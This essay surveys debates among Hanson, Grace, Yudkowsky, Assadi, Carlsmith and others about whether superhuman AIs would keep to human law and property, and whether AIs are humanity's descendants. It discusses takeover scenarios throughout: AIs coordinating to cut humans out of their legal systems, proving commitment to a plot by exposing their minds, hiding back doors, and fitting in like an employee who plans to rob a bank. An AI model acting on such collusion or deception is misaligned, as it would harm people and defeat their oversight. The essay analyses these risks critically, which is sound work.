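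Hanson asked readers to imagine choosing a country to retire in. You would look for people you already knew and liked, low prices and protection from theft. You would hardly choose by how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. Similarly, he argued that once robots are far more capable than people, we should mainly want them to respect our property. He thought we would be safest if they used the same law among themselves as with us, because they would then have their own reasons to maintain it.

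The comparison makes the robot future look safer than it is. Any country you could retire to today is full of humans, most of whom would be at least somewhat reluctant to rob the old, and you could leave if you chose badly.

The researcher Katja Grace replied that an AI that wanted what was good for you would in principle be far better than one that only traded with you. She compared what you gain by trading with the world economy to what you would gain if that economy were devoted above all to pleasing you. But she expected law to matter more in practice, as long as no single AI became more powerful than the rest of society.

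Her reason was that people would struggle to tell what a superhuman AI's values are. You can't predict how a much cleverer mind will pursue a goal, so you can't easily work out the goal from what it does. We already have this trouble with companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but would find it virtually impossible to establish whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. And if an AI's makers did know its values, everyone else would still have to trust the makers. This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's approach, but it only shows that people could more easily notice when an AI breaks a rule than tell what it values. For the rules to work, somebody must also be able to punish an AI that breaks them.

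### Cutting people out of the law

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would do so on our behalf. On the day of the heritage post, Hanson also published "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", in which he argued that even completely selfish agents can cooperate if they spend somewhat more on policing. Yudkowsky thought AIs would cooperate too well. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers, so AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". He therefore feared the rise of AI even if no single project pulled ahead. Hanson's own post adds to this worry. He suggests there that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove that they will keep their commitments, and they could use the same method to prove their commitment to a plot.

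Grace had also expected law to fail once AIs were much more powerful than people, but she partly changed her mind in *might law save us from uncaring ai*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of the powerful without being reported, and every recruit has to consider that the next such majority may leave them out. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, and the minority's weakness doesn't matter much as long as enough separate agents hold the power. Three AIs with half the world's power between them could agree on a takeover far more easily than millions of AIs sharing the same power.

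Grace worries most about an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs. If all AIs expect other AIs to side against humans, they hardly need to conspire. They also have less reason to fear being the next target, because no equally obvious line separates some AIs from the rest. She would therefore like a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, all living under the same laws. Hanson gives similar advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, but adds that he isn't claiming robots' values make no difference.

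Assadi goes further in *The case for AI property rights* (last revised in January 2026). He wants people to give AIs property so that the AIs have something to lose if property rights collapse. He points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. In his view they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also doubts that AIs could coordinate as well as Yudkowsky feared. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that if several AIs jointly built another to enforce a treaty, one might hide a back door in it.

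That is a fair description of present systems, but AIs far more capable than people might learn to read each other much better. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly or if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else. Joe Carlsmith doubts more generally that legal incentives would bind very powerful AIs.

One of Assadi's historical cases seems to count against him. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as Jefferson's policy encouraged, but Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi regards this as a serious mistake because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. But these consequences did not save the Cherokees, and white Americans do not seem to have concluded that their own farms would be next. Grace worries about this kind of dividing line. Assadi expects expropriation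 to be more likely if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets ours than if AIs develop gradually inside organizations that also include people.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson expects old ems to retire and run at slower speeds, which would give them the same interest in stability as retired humans. He still considers war and revolution among ems the main long-run risk to people. If ems run at a thousand times human speed, they could go through several thousand years of history in a few human years. A person who hoped to live on savings for thirty years would then need the ems to respect them for 30,000 years of em history.

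## Whether AIs count as descendants or rivals

Ems begin as copies of particular people, so calling them our descendants takes little argument. An AI that a company trains has no human parents and no DNA, but in 2023 Hanson argued that such AIs will still be our descendants and that treating them as rivals is a mistake. He had offered the evolved vision as a forecast in 2008, and was now using it to say how people should feel about AI.

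### A very wide family

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson takes the word "descendant" from the general theory of Darwinian selection. Some things tend to cause similar things to exist later, and those later things have the same tendency. Hanson calls the later things descendants, however the copying happens. It can happen through culture as well as DNA, so a stranger who picks up your habits is, to some extent, your descendant. Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

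If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants too. Hanson doesn't think they are worth much, since they share very few features with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that copies itself will probably die out as well, though it might start a longer lineage if it could vary its copies. If your novel leads other authors to write similar ones, Hanson counts both the books and their authors as your descendants, though novels need people in order to reproduce far more than people need novels.

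Nearly everything we do leaves descendants in this sense, so the label alone doesn't settle how we should treat them. Hanson therefore ranks descendants as more worth indulging if they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants and are more likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to rank highly because they are already inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can. But people disagree about whether AIs would harm our other descendants. Someone who expects AIs to kill everyone can accept Hanson's definition and still rank them among the descendants least worth indulging.

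The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more cautious in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks superintelligent AI might be our "worthy descendants" if it carries on much of what is worth preserving in humanity, but he also sees a significant chance that it would drive us extinct.

### Mind children

Hanson's best-known version of the argument is *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which Quillette published in August 2023. He grants that evolution made us fear strange and powerful rivals living alongside us, but says that natural selection also favours instincts to help our descendants, including those who differ greatly from us. He defines "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like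 laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they help build. He concludes that fighting AIs because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson compares creating AI to settling space. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth for fear that space people will one day outnumber Earth people and perhaps kill them. Hanson replies that space people do not exist yet, so they are some of our possible descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space.

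That exception could cover everyone, depending on what we count as a gene. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson conflates several lines of inheritance. A person carries DNA, culture and gut bacteria, and what helps one of these may harm another. If machines inherited our culture and replaced us, our culture would survive but our DNA would not. On this view, people who are hostile to AI are not making a mistake, because they are defending one lineage against competition from another.

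Hanson also says that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense to promote your own side. So his argument applies best to the decision to create human-level AIs, and it offers much less reassurance about living with them afterwards.

Even if Hanson is right about selection, it doesn't follow that anyone should care what selection favours. People who use contraception and never have children fail by the standard of DNA, but few of them would see that as a reason to stop. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* calls his argument an appeal to nature. It imagines aliens who offer parents a machine that alters eggs and sperm so that their children will care only about building pyramids to the sun god Ra and will enslave everyone else to help. The parents do nothing wrong by refusing. The essay also rejects a machine that would make children's values exactly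 match their parents', because this would take too much freedom from the children. Someone can therefore accept a wide range of descendants without accepting all of them.

Hanson makes a better argument in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post from May 2023. People tend to favour their own family or region, which makes evolutionary sense because it spreads their genes or culture. They then extend this habit to any division where the other side feels very different, and AI feels about as different as anything can. Selection could not have shaped the habit to deal with expansion into new territory, so Hanson thinks we should trust it less here. This argument doesn't depend on a duty to obey natural selection. But it only discredits a gut feeling, and many people fear AI because of arguments about what it would do. Our fondness for descendants is also a product of selection, and Hanson may have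 stretched it too far by applying it to AIs.

### Fear of AI as fear of change

Hanson had already written in April 2023, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, that part of the hostility to AI is "simply fear of change". He then recorded a series of conversations with people with various views on the risk. He argued to them that human values have changed enormously, mostly for reasons other than rational argument, and would keep changing without AI, probably faster. Later generations would grow richer and more capable than earlier ones and push them aside, perhaps violently. AIs might do all of this too, so he said that anyone who worries more about AIs than about future humans has to point to a difference that matters.

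The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several of the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In his account, Katja Grace suggested that people's means keep changing while their deeper values, such as enjoying life, stay much the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared less about happiness than we do, and that people can't reliably tell which of their goals are deep. Grace then described a future she would clearly dislike, in which something with no experiences makes a number in a ledger go up. Hanson thought companies would build AIs with experiences if customers wanted them. Grace doubted that buyers would think much about the long-term ethics, and suspected that some would prefer servants who felt nothing.

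Grace's ledger is a good answer to the symmetry argument because it relies on something more specific than strangeness. Descendants with brains like ours will almost certainly have experiences, however odd their customs, but we know much less about whether AIs will. A company could also satisfy its customers with an AI that only seemed to enjoy things.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and thinks it will very likely destroy everything of value, disputed the history. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz expected an average ancient Greek to approve of much of the modern world after the initial shock, and to accept most of our values on reflection. Hanson listed changes that would bother such a person, including our neglect of the gods, family lineage and our elders. Mowshowitz replied that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC. This is some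 evidence that human cultures differ within a range that humans can tolerate, but nobody has comparable evidence about AIs.

Hanson complained that people hold AIs to a much stricter standard than their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed and said they should. But when Mowshowitz asked what would make him wish that nobody had built AI, Hanson said it would have to be a future he liked less than one where humanity lived for some further time and then died out. A vast, uniform future would disappoint him, though he found the usual example, an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, implausible. So both men would reject some successors, but they differ greatly over how likely those successors are.

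The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cared most about the pace of change. He thought people could accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's values, about half are left after 69 generations ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$). That takes roughly 1,700 years for humans, but only about 35 years if a new generation of AIs arrives every six months. Both lineages end up equally far from where they started, but people alive today would have to live through the AI change, with little time to notice that something had gone wrong and correct it.

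Some opponents of AI don't fear change as such. The bioethicist James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, defends the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings, as he has for many years, but rejects "completely alien machine minds". Hanson could reply that Hughes is simply partial to humans, which is Hanson's main explanation for the whole dispute and one he was still defending in September 2026, in a post titled "Don't Other AIs". His evidence is that people who worry about AI tend to hold a cluster of views together, for example that AIs will be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting. But we would see the same cluster if people had first concluded that AIs will be very unlike us and then worked out what that implied.

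### Too strong an argument?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. Hanson (2025) reviewed it the day it came out, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* As he paraphrases the book, you can't predict much about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was trained, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. A powerful AI, the argument goes, will therefore want something strange and kill us to get it. Minds that feel joy are also rare among possible minds, so the AI probably won't feel any.

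Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much, because selection and training change human descendants as well. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the same reasoning implies that they will want something strange and kill us. He also doubts the argument's claims that joy is very rare, that we can predict nothing about later wants from past training, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. People might instead watch how AIs behave over a long period and reward them accordingly.

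When the review reappeared on another forum, a commenter named Falk Lieder supported the doubt about training by arguing that a taste for ice cream was predictable. He said evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things like sugar and fat, and these also respond to new things that resemble the old ones. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have foreseen from natural selection. Both can be right if we can predict that a trained mind will want some unintended things but not which ones, and that would still leave a good deal to worry about.

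The best reply to the charge of proving too much came from a commenter under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, who compared values to the design of an engine. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to the blueprint will ruin one, but a competent engineer can change the blueprint and improve the engine. Similarly, the commenter thought joyful beings could preserve joy by deliberately making other joyful beings.

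This shows that the book's argument doesn't count against all change. But Hanson believes that human values have mostly changed without anyone designing the changes. If he is right, the reply also counts against a human future in which values drift, which the commenter seemed content with.

### If drift is that bad

Carlsmith developed this idea in a 2024 essay. He divides Hanson's case for symmetry into two claims: that AIs will be more like us than people fear, and that future humans will be less like us than people expect.

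Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for his claim that AIs will be similar to us. Hanson expects companies to design AIs to fit into human jobs and social roles, and concludes that they will share many of our values. But an employee can fit in at a bank for years while planning to rob it. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives would still protect people once AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson attributes peace among today's firms and nations to law and competition, but humans still staff all of their armies and police forces.

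One commenter thought Carlsmith had overlooked Hanson's view that AIs may never form a single side, which would make a united revolt less likely. Clever people, for example, could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. Another reader replied that a fight among AIs might go just as badly for us if none of them cared about people.

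Carlsmith is more interested in the claim about future humans. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much our values would horrify the ancient Greeks if they reflected on them, but he grants the claim for the sake of argument. If human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants made a world that was worthless by our lights, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over it, including over future humans. The symmetry argument is a reason to treat the two cases alike, but we could do that by relaxing about both or by worrying about both.

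Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks didn't fix our values in place. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly any successor would be glad. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be pleased that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they left us alone. Perhaps we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would be relieved that he hadn't stopped later people from abolishing it. But Hanson can't easily use this example, because he denies that reason had much to do with such changes. He seems to want the Greeks to be horrified by us even on reflection, and also wants us to follow their example by not interfering.

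More control needn't mean fixing today's opinions forever, since people can leave room for changes they would endorse after thinking. Carlsmith also doesn't accept Hanson's talk of brainwashing. If a boulder is about to roll onto a button that creates Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and you divert it to one that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about shaping the values of future people, and he credits Hanson with noticing something that others neglect.

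Carlsmith shows what we should want if drift is that bad, but not that anyone could control it well. According to Lantz, Hanson told Mowshowitz that controlling values worldwide would take some kind of global government, which carries enormous dangers and which people have little experience running. This is probably Hanson's strongest defence, and it doesn't depend on AIs being our children.

### What present models inherit

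In 2008, Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky a vision of AI that learns everything afresh from raw data. Companies instead train present models on huge amounts of human writing, from which the models absorb languages, sciences, jokes and arguments about Plato. This supports Hanson's view that AI needs inherited content. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups such models with language and print, which also transmit beliefs and values that come from people.

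But human writing contains every sort of motive. A model that has learned to predict text should be able to continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter, and doing this well requires understanding both characters. A detailed knowledge of kindness would be as useful for exploiting kind people as for being kind. Developers then train the model further to show some kinds of behaviour and suppress others. So the model learns a range of motives and behaviour from culture, and later training strongly influences which of them it acts on.

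Hanson recognizes that exposure alone doesn't pass on values. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* he says that the makers and customers of AIs roughly choose the values implicit in what AIs do, and constantly test them, including in unusual situations. Lantz reports that he compares this to raising children, who at first only act as if they shared our values and eventually come to hold them. Children, however, start with human brains. And until an AI is strong enough to ignore its owners, nobody can test how it will behave with that strength.

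AIs may also retain less of what they inherit from us over time. Hanson expects AI values to drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy, then to keep drifting with less human influence once they dominate it. He thinks our AIs will still differ from those of an alien civilization as much as we differ from the aliens' biological ancestors. That could well be true, but our AIs might still lack the few things we cared about most.

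### When selection weakens

Since then, Hanson has become much more worried about human culture itself. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he argued that evolution between species does more to keep life adaptive than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last couple of centuries, the world's many cultures have merged into far fewer, and famine and war now weed out fewer of the bad ones. Cultures still change internally, but little prevents them from changing for the worse. He sees falling fertility as the clearest proof.

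Hanson still has faith in what competition can do, but he now doubts that there is enough of it. This revises the heritage post, in which valuable content accumulates through competition without anyone arranging it. In 2026 he went further in *The End of Culture*, where he called for deliberate steering to replace accidental variation and selection. He considered the other options, letting society collapse or breaking the world into isolated units, terrible or infeasible. His call for steering is surprising after "Two Visions of Heritage", although he wants it in order to keep culture adaptive, which is different from fixing one team's loves forever.

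AI might offer another way out of cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson observes that people resist letting capitalism run more of human life but seem more willing to let it run the world of AIs. Competition among AIs might then be strong enough to end the drift. He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs so much that they give them rights that shield them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying them to human culture.

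One commenter asked why people would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) also starts from selection among AIs and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Breeders made most dogs friendly by deciding which dogs had puppies. Human customers might do the same for AIs while they are the ones choosing, but they would no longer have that role in a market where AIs mostly traded with each other.

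"The demographic transition revisited", a companion post to *Are AIs really our descendants?*, also disputes the diagnosis. In biology, drift means change without selection, and the post argues that selection is strongly affecting fertility. People have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on children they can't spend on learning and spreading ideas. Ideas once passed mainly from parents to children, so an idea that left its holders childless soon died out. Now most ideas spread between unrelated people and can flourish even if their holders have no children.

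If cultures were drifting independently, we would expect birth rates to rise in some and fall in others. They have fallen across most rich countries, which looks more like selection, though Hanson could answer that these countries now share one culture and so count as a single case. His remedy, more competition, makes sense if the problem is a lack of selection, but it might make things worse if selection already favors ideas that spread at our expense.

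The remedy also fits awkwardly with Hanson's 2023 argument. He called AIs our descendants then because they inherit our culture, but he now hopes they will escape that culture's drift by evolving a different one.
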